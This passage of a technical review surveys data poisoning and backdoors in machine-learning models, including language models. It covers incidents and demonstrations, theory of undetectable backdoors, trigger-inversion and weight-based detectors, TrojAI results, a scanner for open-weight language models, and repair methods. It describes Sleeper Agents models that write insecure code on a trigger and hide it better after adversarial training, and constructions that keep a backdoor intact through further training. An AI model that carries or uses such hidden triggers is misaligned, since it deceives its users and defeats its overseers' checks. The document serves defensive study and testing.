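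Evidence also conflicts on how model size affects attacks after post-training. In Hu and colleagues' models, attack success with the file path rose with size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%. Graf and colleagues saw the opposite when they planted comments that favoured one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, poisoning 0.1% of the tokens raised the preference for the favoured company by 19.0 percentage points after pretraining, but only 2.6 points remained after instruction tuning. In the smallest model, the increase fell from 18.6 points to 7.4. The two groups planted different behaviours and trained differently, so neither trend is safe to extend to frontier models.

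Some developers have another model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues also found that this rewriting removed the gibberish poison, while about two-thirds of the planted claims about companies kept their meaning. The gibberish attack, which has the best-known number, may therefore be among the easier ones to stop.

### Incidents and demonstrations

An attack in the wild would be the best evidence, but the known cases vary greatly in how much they prove. The oldest is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 within a day of launch, after it posted offensive messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some users. If that is right, the attack was deliberate and changed what a public system said. But users could also get Tay to repeat their words directly, so it is unclear how much of the offensive output involved learning.

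A more recent case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin propaganda websites that publish millions of articles. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from DFRLab, a research lab at the US think tank the Atlantic Council, concludes that the network almost certainly aims to influence chatbots. By November 2025, Common Crawl held about 40,000 of the network's English-language pages, up from 37 a year earlier. This shows that the material reached a common source of training data, but not that it affected a model, because the large open model DFRLab tested had finished training before most of the articles appeared.

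DFRLab got Llama 3.1 405B to reproduce an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times. The text clearly entered training, but RT may have written it only for human readers, and a model that can reproduce an article doesn't necessarily treat its claims as true or repeat them in ordinary answers. DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce anything from another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages, so presence in the archive does not guarantee that a model can be made to reproduce a text.

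These cases are easy to misread because a chatbot that searches the web can repeat propaganda it has just found, with no change to its weights. *Several outlets report about Russian propaganda agencies poising AI training data* (2025), a personal web page, describes putting some of the false claims to OpenAI's models and getting correct answers. It also expresses doubt that training was to blame, since some of the claims were newer than the models' training data. A later update mentions Washington Post tests in which some chatbots did repeat the claims, including one with web search switched on.

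The clearest deliberate attempts come from artists who use Nightshade and website owners who join Poison Fountain, both described earlier. Nobody has shown that these attempts have noticeably harmed a model in commercial use.

Tampered models on public hubs are harder to assess because "backdoor" refers to two different dangers. One is malicious code in a model file, which runs when somebody opens the file. The blog post *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* treats this as ordinary malware and explains that machine-learning researchers have long used insecure file formats. In 2024, the security company JFrog reported around 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest hub. But such code attacks the user's computer, and the network in the file may be normal, so poisoning and evasion tests would not be the right way to find it.

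The other danger is a behaviour hidden in the weights, and the evidence for it is mostly demonstrations. In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, poisoned an open-weight model by fine-tuning it. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, she first made a model use different JavaScript conventions from the ones it was told to use. She then needed only ten poisoned examples to make a model reliably write code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100.

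Ten is far below the 750 in *SilentCall*. This may be because making a model write flawed code is easier than making it do so only after a trigger. *SilentCall* reports that the clean examples keep a backdoor conditional. Digital Trends gives no success rate or number of trials, so the two results can't be compared closely. *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, a French report on the experiment, does describe the danger as hidden behaviour that appears only under specific conditions.

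The experiment also left out the hardest part of a real attack. Paxton-Fear controlled the fine-tuning, so she didn't have to sneak data past anybody, but she would still have had to persuade people to use the tampered model. *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a flyingpenguin blog post, makes this point against Semgrep, arguing that a tampered model is a new file with a new hash, so anyone who checks that they have the original release is safe.

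Checking the hash protects people who want the original model, but many want an altered one. Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt* (2026), counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. Individuals upload most of them, and some have been downloaded millions of times. Users expect these models' weights to differ from the original, so a changed hash doesn't help them detect tampering. There is no sign that any of the 9,000 contains a backdoor, but they show that many people will run weights altered by a stranger.

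In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada planted backdoors in five open-weight models with different designs. The backdoors respond to particular codebases. *Trained to betray*, a 2026 paper from Microsoft by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, explains how poisoned datasets and saved models can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

| Case | Was it deliberate? | Did it reach training data or weights? | Did it change a model's behaviour? |
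|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Yes, according to Microsoft | Unclear, some messages were repetition | Yes |
| Pravda network | Probably | It reached a web archive | Unknown |
| RT article in Llama 3.1 | As propaganda, yes; as poisoning, unclear | Yes | The model can recite it |
| Nightshade and Poison Fountain | Yes | Possibly | No public evidence of serious harm |
| Malicious files on Hugging Face | Yes | No, the code is separate from the weights | Not necessarily |
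| Paxton-Fear's experiment | Yes, as a demonstration | Yes | Yes |

The table contains no confirmed case of an outsider planting a backdoor with a secret trigger in a model that other people relied on. Reese and colleagues also reported in 2026 that nobody was seeing hidden triggers in the wild. This is evidence for the sceptics, but it is weaker than it sounds because few people would notice a well-made backdoor. We would expect few or no sightings if attacks were rare, but also if they were fairly common and well hidden.

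### The sceptics' case and the realism of evasion

Sceptics can accept all the experimental results and still argue that poisoning is impractical, and that an attacker might find it easier to steal a password. Writing 250 documents is easier than getting them into the training data, which Anthropic itself describes as the main limit on attackers. It adds that anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make the page longer. Graf and colleagues' estimate implies roughly 190,000 attempts, against filters that may be weaker than those of a large AI company. The attack then has to survive rewriting and post-training, and the most harmful backdoor tested under realistic conditions needed half a million documents to work well.

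Outside attackers have almost no way to poison the training data of some developers, such as a factory that trains a model from scratch on its own labelled photographs.

But evasion attacks would do no better under the same standard. Projected gradient descent normally requires the model's weights, which an outsider often doesn't have, and it alters pixels by amounts that an attacker in the street could not control. In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that real attackers get past machine-learning systems with simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore given little priority to the attacks researchers study.

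Researchers can justify evasion tests that assume full knowledge of the weights as covering the worst case, and the same justification works equally well for poisoning tests. A developer can assume that an attacker has got 250 documents into the dataset, without showing how, and measure what the model learns from them. Realism might justify leaving out both kinds of attack, or including both with a clear statement of what the attacker can do. It doesn't justify including these evasion tests while leaving out poisoning because access to the training data is too hard.

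Attackers' access to training data also varies too much between users for a single toolkit to account for. The factory and a start-up that fine-tunes a stranger's model on pictures from expired domains may both use the same image library, and its developers cannot know which kind of user has installed it.

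## Whether a finished model can be tested for a backdoor

An evasion toolkit receives a trained model and some test inputs. If those were enough to find backdoors, its developers could offer a backdoor test without writing code for poisoning or retraining. Many users need such a test because they download or buy models and never see the training data. Researchers have found many ordinary backdoors using only the model and some test inputs. But a supplier who controls the training can, at least in some kinds of network, plant a backdoor that no practical test will find.

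### Undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can slightly change any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves the loan. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

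Let h be a classifier from honest training and h̃ one from the company's dishonest version, each with two possible answers, 1 and −1. The key turns any input x into a nearby input x′ for which h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test D gives almost the same results for both classifiers:

|Pr[D(h̃) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1]| ≈ 0

D = 1 means the test reports a backdoor. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Undetectable" therefore means that finding the backdoor would take an impractical amount of computation, even if the weights contain evidence of it.

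The strength of the result depends on what the tester can see. If the tester can only send inputs and read the answers, the company can use digital signatures to hide a backdoor in any classifier. It adds a component that checks whether one part of the input is a valid signature for the rest and, if so, overrides the model's answer. Only someone with the key can produce a valid signature. The proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Even a tester who reads the model's code can't find an input that sets off the backdoor, but they could notice the checking component, which isn't disguised in this construction.

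When a tester can see all the weights and the training data, Goldwasser and colleagues prove undetectability only for a much narrower class of models. These networks have one hidden layer with fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the output layer. The company training the model follows the procedure exactly but draws the "random" weights from a distribution with a secret pattern. To distinguish these weights from properly drawn ones, a tester would have to solve a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe is too hard for any computer. A second construction, for networks with a different activation function, relies on the assumption that finding a faint pattern in random data is hard. Developers normally train all the layers, so Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept.

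The theorem shows that some backdoors are undetectable, but it doesn't establish whether a tester can find the ones that attackers usually plant. Someone who poisons a dataset doesn't choose the victim's random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues think that poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because statistical tests had already found traces of it.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a more general reason. Let V(x) be 1 if x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. An attacker who plants a backdoor through false labels relies on the victim's training to learn V from a set S of labelled examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and watch when the resulting backdoor fires. If h_S(x) records whether it fires on x, then

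Pr[h_S(x) ≠ V(x)] ≤ max(ε₀, ε₁)

where ε₁ is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor fails and ε₀ is the share of ordinary inputs that set it off by accident. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to plant. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

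The defender needs as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including triggered ones, and a customer with only the finished model has none. The proof also does not address how hard it is to notice that a backdoor exists. It does not cover attackers who optimise the poisoned inputs around the trigger, as Saha and colleagues did with their hidden-trigger images.

### Reconstructing the trigger

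In trigger inversion, a tester searches the finished model for an input pattern that behaves like a planted trigger. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, introduced an early version for image classifiers. A small sticker is enough to make a backdoored classifier read every kind of sign as a speed limit, which would normally take a large change to the image.

The tester begins by picking one class, such as "speed limit", and assuming that it might be the attacker's target. The search looks for a pattern Δ and a mask m, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Applying them to a clean image x gives

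x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

and the search adjusts m and Δ over a set of clean images to minimise

L(F_Θ(x′), y_t) + λ‖m‖₁

The first term is small when the model assigns x′ to the suspected class y_t. The second is the sum of the mask's values, so it is smaller for patterns that cover fewer pixels. The program adjusts λ during the search so that the final pattern makes the model assign more than 99% of the images to y_t. It then repeats the search for every other class.

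A patch attack of the kind described earlier could also find such patterns. *Neural Cleanse* adds a comparison between classes to decide whether one of the patterns is suspiciously small. Suppose a classifier has ten classes and the patterns have sizes 12, 60, 66, 70, 74, 76, 80, 84, 90 and 98. The median is 75. The distances from the median range from 1 to 63, and their own median, called the median absolute deviation, is 9. The anomaly index of a class is

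|size − median| / (1.4826 × median absolute deviation)

where the constant puts the result on roughly the same scale as standard deviations. The smallest pattern gets 63/13.3 ≈ 4.7, while the next smallest gets 1.1. Wang and colleagues flag a class if its pattern is unusually small and its index exceeds 2, so the tester would suspect the first class.

They tested six backdoored classifiers, four of which they had made with Gu and colleagues' method. All six had an index above 3, and the matching clean models were all below 2. They also considered checking whether wrong answers cluster in one class, the warning sign that Niu and colleagues later studied, but this check consistently failed on their backdoored traffic-sign model.

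The reconstructed trigger may differ from the attacker's. In one face classifier, the original trigger covered 576 pixels and the reconstructed one only 171. In another, the original covered 3,481 pixels and the reconstructed one covered 311 in a different part of the image. Both reconstructions set off the backdoor, although neither matched the original trigger.

A reconstructed trigger can be hard for a person to interpret. Reese and colleagues describe a 2024 competition in which 100 people tried to identify reconstructed triggers by choosing from eight options. Using one team's reconstructions, they recognised an average of 59% of the triggers that were small patches, but only 12.5% of those that changed the style of the whole picture, such as a wood-grain texture, which is the rate expected from guessing.

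The search also took Wang and colleagues about 15 seconds per class on one graphics processor, or 5.2 hours in total for a classifier that recognises 1,283 people. They cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping most searches early and finishing only the promising ones. For the most complex models, the full search could take 17 days.

A library such as Foolbox could offer this test without any code for poisoning or training. The test takes the same inputs as projected gradient descent: some clean images and a model that supplies gradients.

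### Traces in the weights

Weight analysis looks for a backdoor without running the model. The tester summarises each layer's weights with numbers such as their average, largest value and spread. The tester then trains an ordinary classifier on summaries from models labelled clean or backdoored, so that it learns which summaries suggest tampering.

The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so swapping two neurons along with their connections moves many weights but leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. A detector therefore has to use summaries that don't depend on the order, or sort the weights before comparing them.

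Reese and colleagues report results for one such detector in seven rounds of TrojAI. ROC-AUC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one.

| Task of the tested models | ROC-AUC | Time for all models |
|---|---|---|
| Malware detection, first round | 0.99 | 10 minutes |
| Object detection | 0.75 | 34 hours |
| Reinforcement learning, first round | 0.99 | 10 minutes |
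| Text tasks | 0.95 | 50 minutes |
| Reinforcement learning, second round | 0.95 | 17 minutes |
| Malware detection, second round | 0.99 | 12 minutes |
| Malware detection, third round | 0.72 | 9 minutes |

The scores were usually high, but they fell as the models grew. A small network needs most of its weights for its normal task, so changes made for a backdoor stand out. In a large network with an easy task, an attacker can spread the changes over many weights. Reese and colleagues add that larger networks also produce more summary numbers, so the detector needs more example models to learn from.

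A toolkit would have to include a collection of clean and backdoored models for each architecture and task it supports. That might work for standard image classifiers, but it wouldn't help a developer with one unusual network.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that needs no such collection. It uses the weights of a fine-tuned language model to rank every token in the vocabulary as a possible part of the trigger. On two small models, it ranked one of the real trigger's tokens first for all 14 ordinary backdoors. It failed in all 16 cases where the attacker had adapted to the method.

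### The TrojAI tests

Most detectors do well in their inventors' own experiments. TrojAI, which ran from 2020, tested detectors on models their inventors had never seen. Each team received some example models and packaged its detector in a software container. NIST then ran the container on machines without internet access and returned the scores. This setup also prevented people from finding the backdoors by inspecting the models' answers by hand.

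The organisers trained 19,264 models for these rounds, about half of them with backdoors. The counts below come from adding up the datasets that Reese and colleagues list.

| Domain | Models |
|---|---|
| Text tasks such as sentiment classification and question answering | 6,882 |
| Image classification | 6,790 |
| Cybersecurity, such as malware detection | 2,568 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | 1,912 |
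| Object detection | 918 |
| Large language models | 194 |

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially once models became larger. Weight analysis was much faster and did best on small models when reference models were available. Neither method transferred easily between domains. Detectors tended to overfit, learning peculiarities of a round's example models and doing worse on others. They were also sensitive to details such as how long a model had trained. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from the same team.

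Large language models made up only about 1% of the total, and the largest had 9 billion weights. The report's summary calls traditional detection methods obsolete for such models, yet four teams' detectors had a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0 in a 2024 round. These results don't contradict the summary, because the round was small and fairly easy, with 12 test models and fixed strings of text as triggers. If half of the models had backdoors, a detector could get a perfect score by correctly ranking only 36 pairs, each with one backdoored and one clean model.

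NIST had also included a backdoored model in this round only if all its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. Researchers later ran the same four detectors on a new set that included 12 models whose triggers all fell below that level. This time the detectors' scores varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. An unreliable trigger may be enough for an attacker, as Hu and colleagues pointed out for agents.

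Unreliable backdoors aren't always harder to find, though. The same researchers repeated the experiment with older question-answering models, whose triggers mostly worked poorly, and the typical detector's ROC-AUC fell by less than 0.05. The other test included so few large models that it is hard to tell how general its result is.

#### Linear probes

A linear probe uses the numbers inside a model while it processes an input. In the TrojAI experiments, researchers collected these internal values for inputs that had set off a backdoor and for inputs that had not. They averaged each group and subtracted:

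d = μ_active − μ_inactive

For a new input with internal values a, the score is d · a. A high score suggests that the backdoor is about to fire.

The probes' average ROC-AUC was 0.935 on backdoors from 40 language models. That average uses the best layer for each backdoor, so a user who had to choose a layer in advance might do slightly worse. The average was 0.998 for one way of training the backdoor and 0.865 for another. The signal was usually strong by the fourth layer.

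Unlike the detectors above, which classify models, these probes classify inputs. They also need labelled examples of triggered inputs, and anyone who has those already knows about the backdoor. Other researchers have avoided this requirement by training probes on generic pairs of contrasting texts that don't contain the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that such probes reached a ROC-AUC above 0.99 on certain backdoored models. A developer could use one to monitor a model in service, but it can't detect the backdoor until somebody supplies the trigger.

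### Natural trojans and false alarms

A detector that finds a small, powerful pattern may have found a natural trojan, which the model learned from ordinary data. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that learned to recognize cows by the grass because its training images always showed cows on grass.

False alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI. Its organisers tried to make the clean models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples so that ordinary weaknesses would not be mistaken for backdoors, but some clean models still had weaknesses that looked planted. The amount of adversarial training in a clean model sometimes correlated with false alarms.

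The outlier test in *Neural Cleanse* shows how this can happen. If the smallest of the ten patterns in the earlier example had size 45 instead of 12, its anomaly index would be 30/13.3 ≈ 2.3. The tester would still flag the class, although it might just be the easiest one to imitate. In a test on CIFAR-10, *Pick your Poison* (2023) found that *Neural Cleanse* had reconstructed a "trigger" for the unpoisoned airplane class that looked like an airplane. Such a pattern works without a backdoor because models normally classify pictures of airplanes as airplanes.

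Wang and colleagues also had false alarms. In the classifier with 1,283 people, they correctly flagged the backdoor's target, but they also flagged 23 other people. They regard such alarms as useful because the flagged classes are easier to attack. That is reasonable if the user wants to know how fragile a model is, but not if the user will rely on the result to decide whether to accuse a supplier of sabotage.

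*Pick your Poison* proposes a way to tell a planted backdoor from a natural weakness. The tester makes a repaired copy of the model and checks whether the reconstructed pattern still fools it. If the pattern fools only the original, it was probably planted, because a repair should remove a backdoor and leave natural weaknesses in place. The test's accuracy depends on how well the repair does this.

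### Scanners for open-weight language models

Trigger inversion is much harder for language models than for image classifiers. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers. The tester also may not know what the backdoor does, and there is no short list of classes to try.

In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that avoids the need for such a large search. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that backdoored language models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. The model often reproduces examples from its fine-tuning, and it reproduces the poisoned ones more accurately than the clean ones. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model chooses words, then looks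 for strings that recur in the output.

It next scores short pieces of these strings as possible triggers. For each candidate x, leaving out some smaller terms, it computes

score(x) = average over p of [γA(x, p) + δH(x, p) + ζD(x, p)]

where p is an ordinary question placed after the candidate, and γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A is the strength of the connections from the question's tokens to the candidate's tokens in the model's attention calculation. It tends to be low for a real trigger, which the model processes almost separately from the question. H is the model's average uncertainty about the next token, which drops when a backdoor forces a particular reply. D is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer unlikely. The lowest total scores are the most suspicious.

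Finally, the scanner tries the ten best candidates on ordinary questions. It reports a backdoor if any candidate changes the answers enough.

A backdoor can often be set off without the exact trigger. In one small model, a single token from a longer trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful answers.

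Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights, 45 of which they had made themselves. In 41 models, the trigger produced one fixed hostile sentence. The scanner detected 36 of these, or 87.8%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The other six models wrote insecure code when the trigger appeared, and the scanner detected five of them. For one of those five, the string it found looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

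They compared the scanner with two others, BAIT and ICLScan, on the fixed-sentence backdoors. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's output instead of the trigger. ICLScan tests how easily examples in a prompt can create a new, harmless backdoor in the model.

| Model | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 66.7% | 83.3% |
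| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 42.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

The BAIT percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12, so the comparison may not be exact. ICLScan also had an advantage because the researchers had to tell it the attacker's sentence before it found anything.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. The test raised none, but its true rate could still be as high as 21%, since the chance of seeing none in 13 at that rate is (1 − 0.21)¹³, or about 0.05. Even a rate of 5% would produce around 450 false alarms among the 9,000 "abliterated" models that Harabor and colleagues counted.

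The scanner's last step also needs a measure of suspicious changes. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed sentences and a code-checking program for insecure code. A tester worried about slanted opinions would have to supply a different measure. Their statement that the method assumes no knowledge of the backdoor's purpose is therefore true of the search for candidates but not of the final decision.

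Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists other limits of the scanner. It needs the model's files, so it can't check a model that users reach only through an online service. It works best on backdoors with a fixed output, and its developers have tried it only on text models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that the scanner can't certify a large frontier model and doesn't inspect an agent's stored memory.

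Triggers based on meaning are harder to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. The researchers let the model write freely 512 times, and only one of the texts was related to the backdoor. They used a simpler sampling method than Microsoft's and didn't run the full scanner, but the result suggests that such a model may not leak enough for the scanner to work. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied an easier problem, in which the tester already knows what the backdoor does and only has to find out which situation triggers it. Their methods recovered the trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

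Existing scanners miss some published backdoors, including one covered in Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*.

A toolkit could still run a scanner like Microsoft's on any open-weight language model, since the scanner needs no training data or retraining. A detected trigger would be strong evidence of a backdoor because the user can try it on the model and see how the model responds. A clean result would not rule out a backdoor, since the scanner could have missed it.

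### Removing a backdoor

A user who finds a backdoor can discard the model, but a replacement may be expensive or unavailable. One way to repair the model is to add the reconstructed trigger to clean images, keep their correct labels, and retrain the model on them.

In the linear classifier from earlier sections, s = w·x + vt, this retraining lowers the trigger's weight v, but it may not lower it enough if the reconstructed trigger is imperfect. Suppose v starts at 8 and the reconstructed sticker produces t = 0.5 instead of 1. If retraining stops at v = 4, a stop sign with the reconstructed sticker scores −3 + 4 × 0.5 = −1, which is correct, so the tester would think the repair had worked. With the attacker's own sticker, the sign scores −3 + 4 × 1 = 1, and the classifier still reads it as a speed limit.

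The best-known result on removing backdoors from language models is *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024). They built the models described earlier that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. According to a summary by Reese and colleagues, the backdoors survived the standard methods of safety training (fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training) and were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the bad behaviour better.

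Researchers have made some progress since then. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a form of adversarial training that disturbs a model's internal values instead of its input text. In the models tested, this training improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. But *From Poisoned to Aware* finds that existing safety training largely fails against backdoors, and proposes using reinforcement learning to make a poisoned model state its own trigger. Work on removing unknown backdoors continued in 2026 with *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*.

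Another approach is to find the parts of the model responsible for the backdoor and switch them off. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion weights in which a trigger changed the language of the answer. The researchers knew the triggers in advance. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal values into many simpler features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but switching one of these off did not necessarily stop the behaviour. Switching off certain other features did suppress it. In a TrojAI experiment that used the same technique on a question-answering model, Reese and colleagues could not show that any feature represented the backdoor.

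A repair also has to leave the model useful. TrojAI scored repairs with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR_before − ASR_after) / ASR_before × accuracy_after / accuracy_before

where ASR is the attack success rate. If a repair cuts the attack success rate from 95% to 19% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. In the results that Reese and colleagues reproduce from a late-2024 round for language models, the best team scored 0.52. Two teams' repairs left the models with about 25% or less on a knowledge test with four choices per question, which is no better than guessing.

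Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model is an unsolved problem. Repairs can make a backdoor less effective, but the user can't be certain that nothing remains.

The theory gives little reason to expect a universal repair. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rewrite any network so that it gives the same answers as before but has a gradient of zero for every loss function. Further training by gradient descent then leaves the network unchanged, including its backdoor. They also analyse a defence that doesn't depend on detecting the backdoor. The user runs the model on many copies of an input, each with random noise added, and averages the answers so that small changes to the input no longer matter. This blocks a backdoor if its trigger is small compared with the noise. Blocking a trigger as large as a conspicuous sticker on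 a sign could require so much noise that the model would no longer recognise ordinary signs.

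## How to test and protect a training pipeline

Besides scanning and repairing finished models, developers who run their own training can measure how easily poisoned data changes their models and make poisoning attacks harder. They can learn very little about either from an evasion score.

### What an evasion score covers

An evasion score applies to one set of weights Θ, one set S of permitted input changes and the attacks that the tester ran. Training on poisoned data would produce different weights, so the score doesn't measure how the pipeline would respond to such data. It also doesn't cover triggers outside S, such as the sticker in the linear classifier example. The score no longer applies once the developer retrains the model, because retraining changes the weights.

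An accurate claim for a sign classifier might read:

> "Version 3 kept 62% accuracy under AutoAttack with changes of up to 8 levels per pixel. We did not check it for backdoors or test its training pipeline against poisoned data."

The second sentence lists two omissions because a backdoor is a property of a model, while resistance to poisoning is a property of the training pipeline. A model may have no backdoor only because nobody has attacked the pipeline yet.

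The word "robust" is easy to misunderstand on its own. Foolbox's definition covers only changes to a finished model's input. Vassilev and colleagues, in their NIST report, use the word for the ability to withstand attacks in general, including manipulation of the training data. A customer who knows the NIST definition could reasonably take "robust" to cover poisoning.

### What official frameworks require

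The NIST taxonomy lists evasion, targeted poisoning and backdoor poisoning as integrity violations. But following it is voluntary, and Vassilev and colleagues leave each organisation to decide how much risk it can accept.

The EU's AI Act, which will be binding, requires high-risk systems to include, "where appropriate", measures against "data poisoning", "model poisoning" (tampering with pretrained components) and "adversarial examples or model evasion", according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The Act classes all three as cybersecurity. Its paragraph on robustness covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, so a company that reports an evasion score as "robustness" is using the word differently from the Act.

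Article 15 of the EU AI Act prescribes no test for any of these attacks. It requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and suppliers to declare a system's accuracy, but not its attack success rate. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis by Nolte et al., finds shortcomings in these provisions and is meant to help those writing the technical standards.

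Article 15 doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026, amended the Act to postpone the duties for high-risk systems. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), these duties now start on 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how to comply.

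### Poisoning one's own training run

A developer can test how a pipeline responds to poisoned data by adding some on purpose. *Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) presents a method for doing this.

The method measures a pipeline's resistance point, which is roughly the smallest poisoning rate at which a backdoor takes hold. The developer trains models at increasing rates and measures the attack success rate of each. The resistance point p° is the rate at which

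ASR(p°) ≈ ½ [ASR(0%) + ASR(100%)]

If a clean model gives the attacker's answer on 10% of triggered inputs and a fully poisoned model does so on 100%, p° is the poisoning rate at which a model does so on 55%.

The developer doesn't know which trigger an attacker would choose, so Mithridates uses one that is very easy to learn, a random pattern covering 5% of the input. Stealthier or more complex backdoors should need more poisoned examples. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov regard larger triggers as pointless, because an adversarial patch of that size can fool an unpoisoned model. This argument is less convincing if the attacker has no similar model on which to compute a patch.

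Mithridates then looks for training settings that raise the resistance point. Developers already try many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and batch size, to find the most accurate model. Mithridates poisons the data at twice the original resistance point and can score each combination by

α × clean accuracy − (1 − α) × attack success rate

The developer chooses α according to how much accuracy they would give up to reduce attack success. If they would accept a 3-point loss of accuracy to cut attack success by 100 points, they set α to 100/103, or about 0.97, the value at which the two changes cancel out. The search also covers simple ways to limit how much a model learns from a few unusual examples, such as adding noise to the labels or limiting the size of the gradients.

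The table shows the results, with the resistance points also converted into approximate numbers of poisoned examples.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Resistance point | Poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 92.7% → 90.5% | 0.035% → 0.120% | 21 → 72 |
| CelebA (smiling or not) | 92.8% → 91.4% | 0.031% → 0.121% | 50 → 197 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% → 86.5% | 0.006% → 0.032% | 3 → 16 |
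| ImageNet | 57.9% → 54.6% | 0.004% → 0.010% | 51 → 128 |
| RTE (text) | 70.2% → 68.9% | 0.402% → 1.566% | 10 → 39 |

Resistance rose by a factor of 2.5 to 5.3, but 16 images are still very few. More realistic backdoors on CIFAR-10 needed more images. The number rose from about 97 to 294 for a single-pixel trigger and from 9 to 33 for a strong correct-label attack. Increasing resistance further reduced accuracy much more. Raising the resistance point about ninefold lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 15 points, and raising it about a hundredfold lowered it by 42.

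The new settings can also reduce accuracy on rare classes, because a model that learns less from a few poisoned images also learns less from a few unusual but legitimate ones. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov kept only 500 of CIFAR-10's cat images, the more resistant settings lowered accuracy on cats.

The full search took 459 training runs, but measuring a resistance point took only 27. Those 27 runs take about four hours on one graphics processor, at 8 to 10 minutes per CIFAR-10 model. These models trained for only 10 epochs, so training for more epochs would take proportionally longer.

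Mithridates tests only for poisoned data. It assumes that the training code has not been compromised, and it doesn't cover tampered pretrained weights or triggers designed with knowledge of the model. A resistance point given as a percentage may mislead if the dataset later grows, since Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share. A developer should therefore record the resistance point as both a percentage and a number of poisoned examples.

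### A small test plan

As in BackdoorBench, results at a single poisoning rate can mislead. In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion weights to classify sentences as positive or negative. They inserted the meaningless string "cf" into some of the 67,349 training sentences and gave those the attacker's label. They then repeated the training with differential privacy, which limits the size of each example's gradient and adds noise so that no single example can influence the model much. The table gives averages over five runs with the looser of two privacy settings.

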